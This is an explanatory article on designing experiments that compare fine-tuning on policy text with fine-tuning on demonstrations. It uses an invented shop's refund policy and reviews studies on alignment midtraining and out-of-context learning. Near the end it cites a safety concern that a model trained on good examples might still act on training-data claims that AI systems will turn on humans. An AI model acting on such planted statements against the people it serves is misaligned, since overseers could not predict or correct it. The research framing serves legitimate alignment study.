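# Designing head-to-head comparisons of rule-text and demonstration fine-tuning

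## Rule text and demonstrations as training data

Developers shape a language model's behaviour largely by choosing what text to train it on. To make a model follow a policy, they can train it on rule text, which states or discusses the policy, or on demonstrations, which pair a prompt with a reply that follows the policy, usually without mentioning it. Some developers use both. Anthropic, for example, uses the written constitution of its Claude models to produce texts that teach the constitution and conversations that follow it.

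Comparing the effects of rule text and demonstrations is difficult. A page of rules and a thousand sample replies differ in length and format, and they usually enter training at different points, so researchers can easily mistake an effect of extra text for an effect of the rules.

### One refund policy, three kinds of training text

The running example is an assistant model that handles refunds for Larkfield, an invented shop for household goods. The shop's refund policy has eight clauses:

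1. The customer must ask within 30 days of delivery.
2. The item must be unused, which means that its factory seal is intact.
3. The money goes back to the payment method used for the order, or to a gift card already saved on the customer's account.
4. Clearance items qualify for exchange only.
5. If a technician has marked the item faulty, clauses 1, 2 and 4 do not apply and the customer has a year to ask.
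6. The refund leaves out the delivery fee, unless the item is faulty.
7. A customer with three refunds in the past 90 days goes to a human colleague.
8. Refunds above $500 need a human colleague's approval.

Real return policies are vaguer than Larkfield's. Amazon's, for example, requires items to be in "unused condition" but leaves open what counts as unused. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) presents 40 return cases built around similar ambiguities. Leading models resolved the same case differently, and so did human annotators. Such ambiguity is realistic, but it would spoil a comparison of training data, because a wrong refund could come from a model that never learned the clause or from one that learned it and interpreted it differently. Larkfield's policy refers to the factory seal for this reason. With its wording, a short program can work out the right action from the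 facts of a case, and each clause can settle some case by itself.

τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service work, has the same restriction as clause 3. *LedgerAgent* (2026) reproduces a case in which a customer paid for a $989.70 tablet with a gift card and wanted the refund on a credit card, and the agent offered to send it to the customer's Mastercard. In the Larkfield version, a customer paid for a $60 kettle with a gift card and wants the refund on a Mastercard. The kettle arrived nine days ago, its seal is intact, and clause 8 doesn't apply at that price, so only clause 3 rules out the request.

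| Kind of text | What the model reads | What the model learns to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Rule text | "Larkfield refund policy, clause 3" | "The money goes back to the payment method used for the order, or to a gift card already saved on the customer's account." |
| Demonstration | "Larkfield refund policy", then the kettle case | "I've refunded $60 to the gift card you paid with. I can't send it to the Mastercard." |
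| Reasoned demonstration | The same | "I've refunded $60 to the gift card you paid with. I can't send it to the Mastercard, because that card didn't pay for the order. If we moved gift-card money onto any bank card, a stolen gift card would be as good as cash." |

The demonstration is consistent with more than one rule. A model could fit it perfectly by learning that Larkfield pays refunds to gift cards, and would then get the next customer wrong, who paid by Mastercard. Ruling that out takes more demonstrations with varied payment methods. The rule text covers both customers in one sentence, but it doesn't show an exchange with any customer, particularly one who asks nicely for an exception. The reasoned demonstration falls between the two because its reply includes part of the rule and a reason for it.

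### Two losses

Training works on tokens, the words and word fragments that make up a text. At each position the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss at that position is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next, so a token at 50 percent costs 0.69 and a token at 1 percent costs 4.6. The loss of a passage is the sum over its tokens, and training nudges the model's weights (its adjustable numbers, often billions of them) in whatever direction lowers that sum. For the two kinds of data the sums are:

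$$L_{\text{rule}} = -\log p(\text{rule text} \mid \text{pointer})$$

$$L_{\text{case}} = -\log p(\text{reply} \mid \text{pointer},\ \text{case})$$

The bar means "given". The trained tokens, which count toward the loss, come before the bar, and the model only reads what comes after it. The two losses come from *Programming by Backprop* (Cook, Sapora and colleagues, 2025), which calls them the declarative and the execution loss. The pointer is the text that identifies which policy is in force. It can be a name, such as "Larkfield refund policy", or an arbitrary code like the ones that *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attached to each of its business policies. In a memo or an article, the title can serve as the pointer, and then every token usually counts toward the loss, including the title.

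No reply appears anywhere in the first loss. A model can bring it close to zero by learning to recite clause 3 after the words "Larkfield refund policy, clause 3", and go on sending kettle money to the Mastercard. A little calculus shows what would have to be true for the recitation to help. One training step on the rule text changes the weights θ to θ − η∇L_rule, where the gradient ∇L_rule is the direction in which the loss rises fastest and η is the step size. To first order, the loss on the case then changes by

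$$\Delta L_{\text{case}} \approx -\eta\ \nabla L_{\text{rule}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{case}}$$

So the rule text improves the reply to the extent that the two gradients point the same way, and nothing in L_rule makes them do so. In a space of billions of weights, two directions that have nothing to do with each other are almost perpendicular. What can bring them into line is earlier training on text in which the statement of a rule goes together with conduct that follows it. (They can also line up for a dull reason, such as both texts containing the words "gift card", which lowers the loss without improving a single decision.)

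Fine-tuned models do fail in this way, even on something much simpler than a policy. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on one-sentence descriptions of invented celebrities, always with the name before the description. The model learned the sentences but scored near zero when asked to pick the name that goes with a description. Accuracy rose close to the maximum when the researchers added reversals and other inferences that a model had generated from the same sentences. In another of their datasets, where the facts formed a connected hierarchy, plain fine-tuning produced somewhat better than chance accuracy on reversals. The gap between the two losses is therefore a risk whose size depends on the data, and a corpus that spells out a rule's consequences is a different treatment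 from the bare rule.

A model can also learn to complete some tasks under a policy without being able to answer questions about it. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on demonstrations of a policy with deeply nested conditions, then tested it with questions about the policy. The untrained model scored 0.76 with the policy document in the prompt. After fine-tuning, without the document, it scored 0.00, whether it had seen 1,000 or 30,000 demonstrations. Its general instruction-following score barely changed, so it had not simply lost the ability to answer. After the 30,000 demonstrations, the same model completed 36 percent of the tasks that the policy governs.

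### Where each kind of data enters training

Developers train a model in stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model whose data and code are public for every stage, which makes it a convenient example. In pretraining, the model predicts up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, code and similar material. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave as an assistant. Then come 100 billion tokens of midtraining and a shorter stage that accustoms the model to long inputs. Everything after that is called post-training, which in Olmo 3 has three stages: supervised fine-tuning, training on pairs of better and worse replies, and reinforcement learning.

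*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) and *OctoThinker* (2025) both note that "midtraining" has no standard definition, and both use it for a stage between pretraining and post-training that is also intermediate in size. Olmo 3's midtraining data deliberately includes some instructions and written-out reasoning. In the narrower sense that matters for teaching a policy, midtraining is continued training of a base model on documents, before it learns to act as an assistant. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) defines "alignment midtraining" in nearly those words and adds that the documents have no user-and-assistant format.

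The documents are mostly synthetic. A developer gives another model a description of the policy and asks for thousands of texts in the style of pretraining data, such as a staff memo about Larkfield's gift-card rule, a trade-press article on refund fraud that mentions it, or a short story about a shop assistant who applies it. The story shows that a synthetic document need not be rule text. If the assistant in it is an AI and refunds a kettle, the story contains a demonstration in narrative form. Baines and colleagues tried to keep rule text and demonstrations apart. For an invented charter that tells AI dispatchers which crew gets a shipping job, they asked for matched pairs of memos, one describing a clause and one working through an example. But language models, like people, often use examples to explain a rule, and the descriptive memo that Baines and colleagues print still includes one,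 with two named crews and their numbers, to show which crew goes first.

Demonstrations are usually used in supervised fine-tuning, where the model reads a prompt and trains on the reply. This training normally uses L_case, the loss on the reply tokens alone. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own reply, a grader scores it, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. For Larkfield, the grader could be a program that checks which account received the $60. A clause can thus reach the model as a memo during midtraining, as a sample reply during fine-tuning, and as a score during reinforcement learning.

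The kind of data and the training stage are separate choices, though researchers often pair them by habit. Liu and colleagues wrote policy material in question-and-answer form and trained on it with the pretraining loss, which counts every token. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) compared training on documents with training on question-and-answer pairs, starting from a model that was already an assistant. An experiment that uses rule text in midtraining and demonstrations in fine-tuning changes both the kind of data and the stage.

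### Four questions

"Which works better?" can mean at least four things, and the Larkfield developer would have to run a different experiment for each.

- For a fixed budget, which kind of data does more? Train one copy of the model on rule text and another on demonstrations at equal cost, then compare their refunds on new cases.
- Does one kind add anything to the other? Give two copies the same demonstrations, give one of them the rule text as well and the other an equal amount of unrelated text.
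- Which wins when they disagree? Write rule text that sends money back to the original payment method, and demonstrations that pay whatever card the customer names.
- Which lasts? Train both copies further on something else, such as coding, and run the refund cases again.

Different comparisons of rule text and demonstrations can give different answers. Rule text might do much worse than demonstrations on a fixed budget and still add a good deal when combined with them, if it covers clauses that the demonstrations miss. When the two conflict, one might prevail because it came last in training. An advantage measured right after training may also disappear after a few thousand examples of further training.

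Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiment shows how little of this a single comparison settles. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to show concern for animals, using either documents that present such concern as normal professional practice or question-and-answer pairs with similar content. On their 26-question test, the document-trained model scored 77 percent and the other 40 percent. But the documents supplied about 27 times as many trained tokens (5.12 million against 0.19 million), since replies in the question-and-answer pairs averaged only 74 tokens. The result therefore doesn't settle the fixed-budget question, and Brazilek and Tidmarsh describe it as a comparison of whole pipelines. Both datasets favoured animals, so the experiment didn't test conflict between them. It is more informative about durability, because the documents' lead had disappeared after 5,000 samples of unrelated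 instruction training.

Liu and colleagues come closer to testing whether adding rule text to demonstrations helps. On their hardest set of nested conditions, Qwen3-32B scored 36 percent after training on 30,000 demonstrations, and 47 percent when it was first trained on policy material. That material was far from pure rule text, since it included simulated scenarios, model replies and the demonstrations themselves as well as paraphrases and questions about the policy. Without the scenarios, the score was still 44 percent, which suggests that the rest of the material produced much of the gain, though the demonstrations-only arm also had less training overall. Baines and colleagues addressed several of the four questions in one paper, which required separate fine-tuning sets. In one set, two candidate policies always call for the same action, and in the others the policies differ and the reply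 follows one of them.

### Putting the rule in the prompt

The developer could also skip the training and paste the eight clauses into the prompt. This leaves the weights unchanged, so the prompt must include the full text for every case, and somebody pays to process it each time. Liu and colleagues report that the policy makes up about 35 percent of the input in one customer-service benchmark and that policies in real applications can already reach about 50,000 tokens. Training on a rule aims to produce the behaviour when the prompt contains only the pointer.

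Prompting is a useful reference level in a training experiment because it shows how the model performs when it doesn't have to remember the rule. It usually scores higher than training, but not always. In Lampinen and colleagues' celebrity test, accuracy was near zero after fine-tuning but almost perfect when the whole dataset was in the prompt. On the hardest conditions in Liu and colleagues' benchmark, Qwen3-32B solved 53 percent of tasks with the policy in its prompt, more than either kind of training achieved. The older Qwen2.5-32B solved only 1 percent that way, but 85 percent after training on policy material and demonstrations. It evidently needed training to work through the policy document.

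Current models still sometimes identify a rule correctly but fail to follow it. *ICLWorld* (2026) tests agents on computer and robot tasks that depend on a rule given in the context, and asks them about the rule before they act. In 53 to 69 percent of cases, the agents identified the rule correctly and then failed to carry it out. A refund model that fails after training on rule text may therefore have forgotten the clause, or it may have failed even with the clause in its prompt. Only a comparison with the prompted arm can distinguish these explanations. The experiment also needs an arm with no rule, to measure how often the model succeeds by luck. In *ICLWorld*, such runs succeeded at most 8.1 percent of the time, so luck can explain hardly any of the success with a rule.

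Context distillation combines prompting and training. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) defines it as using a single model as both a teacher that sees the prompt and a student that doesn't. The teacher answers the kettle customer with all eight clauses in its prompt, and the student trains on the answer without the clauses. The student therefore learns from a demonstration, even though rule text was used to produce it, and trains on the policy's wording only if the teacher quotes it. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes a variant in which the student writes the reply and is trained on the teacher's probabilities for each token.

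## What has to be matched for a fair comparison

An earlier dispute over prompting and fine-tuning shows how far an unmatched comparison can mislead. By 2023, several studies had concluded that a model with a few examples in its prompt handles unfamiliar test data better than one fine-tuned on examples. Most of them had compared a very large prompted model, such as GPT-3 (175 billion weights), with a much smaller fine-tuned one, such as RoBERTa-large (350 million). *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison within one family of models, OPT, at seven sizes from 125 million to 30 billion weights, with 16 examples for each method.

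For one task in a study comparing prompting with fine-tuning, models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the test pairs shared words that suggest the wrong answer. Prompting a 30-billion-parameter model beat fine-tuning a 350-million-parameter one by 9 percentage points, which is roughly the comparison earlier studies had made. When both methods used a 13-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning won by 11 points, and at 30 billion the two were about equal.

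Model size is easy to match when comparing rule text and demonstrations, because both arms can start from the same model. The other differences are harder to remove, because many of them are inherent in the data.

### Tokens, steps and money

The size of a dataset depends heavily on whether one counts all its tokens or only those the model is trained to produce. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned their dispatcher models on 8,192 demonstrations of 300 to 1,200 tokens each, or about 6.1 million tokens in total at the midpoint of 750. They computed the loss only on the reply, usually one line that names a crew. The reply is about 2 percent of a demonstration, so the models trained on about 123,000 tokens. A document corpus of the same length would train on nearly all of its 6.1 million tokens, about 50 times as many.

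Their actual documents were far longer than that in total. The table compares the demonstrations with one of their larger document runs. An optimiser step is one update of the weights, computed from a batch of text.

| | Demonstrations | Documents about the charter |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the dataset | about 6.1 million | 47.5 million |
| Trained tokens in one pass | about 123,000 | 47.5 million |
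| Passes | 2 | 4 |
| Trained tokens in the whole run | about 246,000 | 190 million |
| Optimiser steps | 512 | about 1,450, half of the text being general filler |

The documents outweigh the demonstrations by almost 800 to 1 in trained tokens, but by less than 3 to 1 in optimiser steps. Steps matter because the loss is normally averaged over the batch, so a demonstration batch with about 480 trained tokens can move the weights roughly as far as a document batch with 262,144, though in a noisier direction.

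Unclear token counting causes inconsistencies even within one paper. In a variant of the experiment, 164 of the demonstrations contradict the documents. Baines and colleagues give the size of that subset as 45,000, 80,000 and 180,000 tokens in different places. It contains about 2,500 trained tokens per pass.

Matching trained tokens exactly would also produce an odd experiment. The charter documents average about 1,000 tokens, so 123,000 trained tokens would cover only about 123 of them, compared with 8,192 solved cases. An alternative is to repeat the smaller dataset until the totals agree. Kou, Shi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Inject, Align, Recover*, a study of facts rather than policies. They compared training on documents and then questions with training on questions alone, and gave the questions-only arm 11 to 21 passes so that it used as many tokens. On one corpus, the extra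 passes raised accuracy by 4 to 5 points for both models tested, while the full document method gained 8.1 points with one of them. More training alone would explain a good part of the documents' apparent advantage there. On the other corpus, the extra passes made no difference to one model and made the other worse. Matching tokens by repetition can therefore weaken an arm, so the token-matched arm should run alongside the ordinary version.

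Another way to close the gap is to count the prompt tokens in the loss. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) gives a general formula for this:

$$L = -\frac{\lambda_p \sum \log p(\text{prompt tokens}) + \lambda_r \sum \log p(\text{reply tokens})}{\text{number of tokens with non-zero weight}}$$

Standard fine-tuning on demonstrations sets λ_p to 0 and λ_r to 1. Setting both to 1 treats a demonstration like a document, so all 6.1 million tokens count toward the loss. Most of those tokens would train the model to write customers' messages, which a refund assistant doesn't need to do. The choice can affect the result slightly. In *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025), the same model trained on the same 30,000 examples scored 39.4 when the loss included the prompt and 38.7 when it did not.

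Matching the datasets by cost gives yet another answer. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared human and synthetic preference data (pairs of replies with a label for the better one) at equal cost instead of equal number. It estimated that a human example costs $1.30 and a synthetic one about one cent, so $1,000 buys 769 human examples or roughly 98,000 synthetic ones. For training helpful assistants, synthetic data did at least as well at every budget where both were tried. Human data overtook the best synthetic result only at $13,000, and only for two of three models.

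The work needed to produce policy data depends on the domain. Each charter document went through a draft, a rewrite and a review, and about 81 percent passed, so the pipeline wrote about two and a half documents, counting drafts and rewrites, for each one it kept. The dispatch demonstrations took almost no work, because a model wrote 100 templates once and a script filled them in and computed the right crew. Larkfield could do the same, but a hospital whose demonstrations need a doctor's judgement could not.

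A developer deciding how to use a budget should match the two arms on spending, including computing time, which depends mainly on the tokens read. A researcher who wants to know which kind of text a model learns more from should run the comparison twice, once with equal tokens read and once with equal trained tokens. Matching tokens read favors documents, while matching trained tokens favors demonstrations. If the same arm wins both times, the choice of token count can't explain the result. If the winner changes, the researcher should report which count each result depends on.

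### Repeating a rule and rewording it

A model that has read clause 3 many times in the same words can predict each word from those before it, so it learns very little from further repeats. The gradient on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token, so it is 50 times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5. The model can reach a high p by memorizing the sequence of words alone. A rewording such as "Paid by gift card? Your refund goes back on it" uses a different sequence, so the loss rises again unless the model has learned something that the two sentences share.

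In *Taken out of context* (2023), Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German". They then asked the model to reply as Pangolin, without mentioning German or showing an example. After training on 300 copies of each description, the model did the right task at most 6 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent before training, a difference they attributed to noise in the scoring. After training on 300 rewordings of each description, it did the right task 17 percent of the time.

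They also varied the share of rewordings while keeping the dataset the same size, and added demonstrations of three other chatbots. Accuracy was near zero without rewordings, but clearly above the untrained model's when 10 percent of the descriptions were rewordings. GPT-3 is old and 17 percent is low, so these results are weak evidence about current models. The design is still good because it changes the variety of wording while holding the number of examples fixed. One flaw is that some rewordings added details missing from the original sentence.

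"Paraphrase" can also cover different treatments. Lampinen and colleagues added two kinds of generated text to their training data. For one, they asked a model to reword and reverse a single sentence. For the other, they gave it the whole dataset and asked what followed from a document in combination with the rest. Both kinds improved fine-tuning on their hierarchy of invented facts, even on questions that only rephrased a trained statement. For Larkfield, the second prompt might produce "A customer who paid by gift card can't have the money on a Mastercard", which comes close to answering the kettle case. An experiment should have one arm with rewordings only and a separate arm for inferred consequences.

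Whether the rewordings share a document also matters. Lampinen and colleagues got better results from their augmented data when they split documents into single sentences and trained on each separately, though without augmentation splitting sometimes hurt results. They suggest that once a document has stated a fact, the context makes the next statement of it easy to predict, so the model learns less from it. One memo that explains clause 3 five times is therefore a different treatment from five short memos that each explain it once.

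More recent work found limits to the benefit of paraphrasing. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), repeating a source text helped up to about 20 exposures, after which performance fell sharply. With nine paraphrases, performance kept improving until about 40. The advantage of paraphrasing appeared only in models with at least 7 billion weights, and at 1 billion paraphrasing did slight harm. It also shrank with larger batches. With 256 examples per batch, plain repetition did nearly as well, probably because larger batches mix more general text into each step and so limit overfitting. Batch size may explain why earlier studies disagreed, since Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) reported gains from paraphrasing with batches of 96, while another team reported harm with batches of 2,048.

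Demonstrations may respond to repetition differently than rule text does. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) studied demonstrations whose replies contain long written reasoning. For the same number of updates, repeating a small set could work better than adding new examples, even as the loss on unseen examples rose. Training both arms for ten passes may therefore help one and hurt the other.

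Repetition is also hard to isolate. If T is the total number of tokens, u the distinct policy tokens, r the number of passes over them and g the general text mixed in, then

$$T = r\,u + g$$

With T fixed, more repetition leaves less room for distinct policy text or general text. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) had this problem with small models trained on 4 billion tokens each. Reducing the share of the target text, and with it the repetition, lowered the loss on unseen target text by 0.23 on average. But general text replaced the target text that was removed, so the experiment couldn't show whether the improvement came from less repetition or more general text. A second series of runs, with g fixed and the total allowed to vary, avoids this problem.

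### Two hundred wordings and two hundred cases

Giving both arms the same number of examples does not make them equal. If one arm gets 200 rewordings of a clause and the other gets 200 refund cases, the arms contain different amounts of information about different things.

One sentence of rule text is enough to state the 30-day limit in clause 1 exactly. The other 199 rewordings add nothing about the policy, although they may make the limit easier for the model to use. Two demonstrations can also establish the limit if one customer asks on day 30 and gets a refund and another asks on day 31 and doesn't. But two hundred demonstrations in which every customer asks in the first week don't show where the limit lies. If 25 of the 200 cases bear on the deadline and their dates are spread at random over 60 days, the nearest cases on either side of the limit will be four or five days apart on average,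 so the data can't show whether the limit is 28 days or 32.

The cases also teach the model things that the sentence leaves out. Customers write "I got it around the start of last month", and the model has to turn that into a number of days. They mention the seal in passing, or ask for two things at once. Rewordings of clause 1 would not cover this, however many were used.

The solution is to vary wording and cases separately. For clause 3, five training sets of 200 items each would do it:

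| Training set | Distinct rules or cases | Wordings of each | Copies of each wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Rule text, repeated | 1 rule | 1 | 200 |
| B. Rule text, reworded | 1 rule | 200 | 1 |
| C. The kettle case, reworded | 1 case | 200 | 1 |
| D. Some cases, reworded | 20 cases | 10 | 1 |
| E. Many cases | 200 cases | 1 | 1 |

Comparing A with B measures the effect of rewording a rule. C, D and E contain the same number of customer messages, all worded differently, so a difference in their results comes from the number of distinct cases. B and C have equally varied wording, but B states the rule, while C applies it to a single case without stating it. The usual experiment compares only B with E, which mixes all of these effects.

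Baines and colleagues built their demonstrations in a way that makes such a grid easy to produce. A script draws the facts of a case, then uses one of 100 templates to write them up as a letter, a telegram, a table or a late-night text message. Training used 90 templates and the test used the other 10. Because the facts and the wording are set separately, the test can include new facts in familiar wording or familiar facts in new wording.

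### Rules worded as prohibitions

Many policies, including most safety policies, list things the model must not do. Clause 3 could read "Never refund a purchase to a card that didn't pay for it". A person would find this about as clear as the positive version, but it may work less well as training text. Baines and colleagues cite *Negation neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that models can learn a document's content imperfectly when it contains negations. That paper's subtitle refers to models that "fail to learn negations in training".

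A plausible reason is that the loss is computed on every token of the sentence, and most of those tokens describe the forbidden act. The model learns to put "Larkfield", "refund" and "a card that didn't pay" together, and only "never" reverses the meaning. A demonstration has less of this problem because the trained tokens in a typical reply describe what the assistant did, as in "I've refunded $60 to the gift card you paid with."

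Wording the rules as prohibitions could make rule text look bad for a reason that rewording would fix. To control for this, the experimenter can add a second rule-text arm of equal length that states the required action instead, and perhaps a third that states both. The experimenter should also count how often each model commits the forbidden act and compare that with the untrained model's rate. An increase over the untrained rate would mean that the text had taught the act it prohibits, which an overall accuracy score could hide.

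Baines and colleagues kept negations of this kind out of their documents. In the charter corpus, they never deliberately named the rival policy of choosing the cheapest crew in order to reject it, and they treated the charter the same way in the corpus for that policy. This makes the experiment cleaner, but its results don't automatically extend to policies that are mostly prohibitions.

### Leaks between the arms

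Rule text written by a model tends to include worked examples, as the dispatch memos do. These examples made up about half of each dispatch corpus by design, and Baines and colleagues separately tested what happens without some of them. Berglund and colleagues checked their rewordings by hand to make sure none showed a chatbot doing its task.

Rule text can also leak into the demonstrations, which is easier to miss than the reverse. This happens when a model writes the demonstrations with the policy in its prompt, as in context distillation, and quotes the policy. If a reply includes "Under our policy, refunds go back to the original payment method", the demonstration arm trains on clause 3 almost word for word. Any advantage over the rule-text arm could then come from the rule text in the demonstrations.

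Writing the replies by script removes this leak. The dispatch replies were lines such as "Assignment: R328=Kest", which left no room for a reason. Scripting does lose some realism, since a useful refund assistant wouldn't answer in one fixed line. Where a model has to write the replies, a filter can catch the obvious leaks. Baines and colleagues discarded documents that repeated 12 consecutive words of the rule text, or 10 of the clause that the document was about. They did this to keep the documents natural, but the same filter would work on demonstrations. It won't catch paraphrases, so someone should also read a sample from each arm and count how many items state a clause and how many apply one. Publishing both counts for both arms would show readers what the experiment compared.

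Test material can also leak into the training data. To prevent this, the dispatch experiment reserved 26 crew names and eight port names for evaluation and discarded any document that used them.

### Chat format and training stage

Demonstrations have the same format as the test, so a model fine-tuned on them learns that format along with the policy. A model fine-tuned on rule text may learn the policy but still respond to test prompts with memos like the ones it was trained on.

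In the dispatch tests, for example, Baines and colleagues tested Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, on cases where the charter's choice of crew was not the cheapest. Before any demonstrations, the version trained on charter documents chose the charter's crew 38 percent of the time, against 7 percent for a control version trained on general text. But the scoring program couldn't parse 79 percent of the control's replies, against 6 percent of the other model's. Among readable replies, the rates were about 35 percent for the control and 40 percent for the charter-trained model, so most of the apparent fivefold effect on policy was due to format. The remaining gap isn't exact either, because the control's readable replies may be unusual in other ways. After both models had trained on the same demonstrations, no more than about 1 percent of replies were unreadable.

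The simplest control is to give every arm the same short training on the answer format, using cases that don't reveal the policy. For Larkfield, these could be questions about opening hours. A more thorough design crosses content with format, putting clause 3 into a chat where a user asks what the refund policy says, and the kettle case into a staff manual as a transcript. *FineInstructions* (2026) shows how to change the format while keeping the length equal. It turned ordinary pretraining documents into pairs of instructions and answers, and kept only as many pairs per document as fitted within the document's own token count, usually about three. The words of the template counted toward that limit.

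The comparison also needs a separate control for when in training each kind of data is used. Baines and colleagues tried the same documents at two points, before instruction training and after nine-tenths of it. A comparison of rule text and demonstrations could do the same with both kinds of data, so that each comes last in some runs.

### Settings that suit one arm

Every training run needs a learning rate, a batch size and a rule for when to stop, and the best choices may differ between documents and demonstrations. Baines and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher for demonstrations than for documents. They also updated all the weights when training on documents, but only a small set of added weights when training on demonstrations. These settings are sensible for a training pipeline, but in a head-to-head comparison they would be two more differences between the arms.

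Both arms should get equal tuning effort, for example by trying the same number of learning rates for each, over a range wide enough that the best value isn't at the edge. Using identical settings doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. If a laboratory has spent a year tuning its settings for demonstrations, using those settings for both arms favors the demonstrations.

The score used for tuning should also be the same for both arms and measure the behaviour of interest. In an experiment on applying an invented mathematical procedure, Lampinen and colleagues chose learning rates and stopping points by the loss on unseen examples of the procedure. That works when the training data are examples, but in a rule-text arm, choosing by the loss on unseen rule text would mostly favour settings that improve recitation. Both Larkfield arms should be tuned on the same set of refund decisions, kept separate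 from the final test.

The stopping rule can change a conclusion. When Mosbach and colleagues kept the version of each model that did best on familiar data, only the largest models did well on the unfamiliar test. Selecting on the unfamiliar data instead made some smaller models look good as well. Kou and colleagues avoided this freedom in how to select a model, in one stage of their method, by fixing 12 candidate settings in advance, choosing among them by a written rule on validation data, and using the test set only afterwards.

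Training software settings can also affect the comparison. The software often packs several short examples into one sequence to save computing time. Baines and colleagues turned packing off for demonstrations because it changes which examples share a batch.

### What the control arm reads

Additional training can change a model even if the text is unrelated to the policy. The dispatch experiment included a control arm whose additional training used only general text, with the same total number of tokens as the document arms. After the same demonstrations, which fitted both policies, the Gemma 3 27B controls followed the charter in 26 to 43 percent of conflict cases, depending on the amount of general text. Some of that variation must be chance, since there was only one training run for each amount. Still, using the wrong control could raise or lower the measured effect of charter training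 by as much as 17 points.

The control arm can also serve as the no-rule arm. Many real shops have a 30-day limit and refund the original payment method, so a model might follow clauses 1 and 3 without Larkfield training. Baines and colleagues adjusted the prices in their cases until the control model chose about equally between the two policies, which left room for an effect in either direction.

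One weakness of general text as a control is that it differs from the policy documents in style, source and subject as well as in leaving out the rule. A closer match removes only the rule under test. Berglund and colleagues did this in an experiment that used reinforcement learning to reward models for positive film reviews and, much more, for answering in German. One model was trained on descriptions of all the invented chatbots. The other was trained on the same data without the descriptions of Pangolin, the German-speaking chatbot, which made up less than 10 percent of the total. After 500 steps the first model answered in German 88 percent of the time, while the second never learned to get the larger reward.

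Demonstrations need such a control when their replies contain extra text. Lampinen and colleagues improved results in their experiment with the invented mathematical procedure by having the model name the type of expression before it answered. To check whether any text about mathematics would have helped, they replaced those remarks with random statements about mathematics, and the benefit did not appear.

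For Larkfield, the best filler would be documents about a second invented shop, on a topic other than refunds, such as delivery slots. The same model would write them, in the same mixture of memos, articles and stories. For the reasoned demonstrations, the best filler would be replies of equal length, with polite remarks about the kettle in place of the explanation.

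## Experiments in which the description and the examples disagree

If a model has trained on both clause 3 and refunds that follow it, a correct refund for the kettle doesn't show whether it learned from the rule or the examples. When the rule text and the demonstrations call for different replies, the model's reply shows which had more influence. Meinke and Evans (2023) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Tell, Don't Show*. In their opening example, a model has to write a London weather report for 2050. The weather reports in its training data contain 2023 temperatures, but the scientific papers there predict warming, so the model could either copy the old temperatures or raise them. They were concerned about safety, because a model whose examples all show good behaviour might still act on statements elsewhere in its training data, such as a claim that AI systems will turn on humans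 in 2028.

### Refusing medical questions

Meinke and Evans fine-tuned Llama-2 7B Chat, a small open assistant model, on short exchanges about problems with body parts and household objects. In these demonstrations, the assistant refused every question about a body part, such as an infected ear, with a reply starting with "Sorry". It answered every question about an object, such as a broken chair, with advice starting with "Sure".

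There were 16 body parts and 16 objects. In each run, Meinke and Evans picked four of each at random and left them out, so the model saw 24 demonstrations. The same training set contained descriptions, which were rule text for the eight missing items: plain statements, outside any chat, that chatbots should answer or refuse questions about, say, knees. GPT-4 wrote 200 phrasings of each instruction. (The appendix prints two prompts for generating these, and both ask for statements in favour of refusing. That is probably a misprint, because the effect reported below could hardly have appeared if every description had said the same thing.)

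Only half of the descriptions went against the demonstrations:

| Missing items | Pattern in the demonstrations | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Two body parts | Refuse | Answer |
| Two body parts | Refuse | Refuse |
| Two objects | Answer | Refuse |
| Two objects | Answer | Answer |

Meinke and Evans repeated the whole procedure 20 times with new random choices. Each time they also trained a model on the demonstrations alone, and compared the two models on the missing items. Their measure is the direction-adjusted effect, the change in log-odds that the descriptions cause in the direction they recommend. For an item x, it is

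$$\text{DAE}(x) = s_x\left(\log\frac{p_{D+S}(\text{Sure}\mid x)}{p_{D+S}(\text{Sorry}\mid x)} - \log\frac{p_{D}(\text{Sure}\mid x)}{p_{D}(\text{Sorry}\mid x)}\right)$$

p_D is the probability from the model trained on demonstrations alone, and p_{D+S} is the probability from the model trained on both demonstrations and descriptions. The sign s is +1 if the described behavior is to answer and −1 if it is to refuse.

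Because the steering is balanced, the sign also cancels side effects. Suppose the extra text makes the model more willing to discuss the body in general, raising the log-odds of answering by b for all four missing body parts. That adds b to the effect for two of them and subtracts b for the other two, so the average doesn't change.

The average effect was 0.58 nats, with a 95 percent confidence interval of ±0.36. A nat is the unit of the natural logarithm, so 0.58 nats multiplies the odds of the recommended reply by about 1.8. Meinke and Evans say this would raise a 1 percent chance of answering to 3 percent, but their own formula gives only 1.8 percent, or 2.5 percent at the top of the confidence interval. The change is small either way, and they call the effect very weak. The 24 demonstrations had a much larger effect. Models trained on them alone picked the right opening word for 95 percent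 of the questions about missing items, and gave "Sure" a median probability of 1 percent for questions about body parts.

### Male and female teachers

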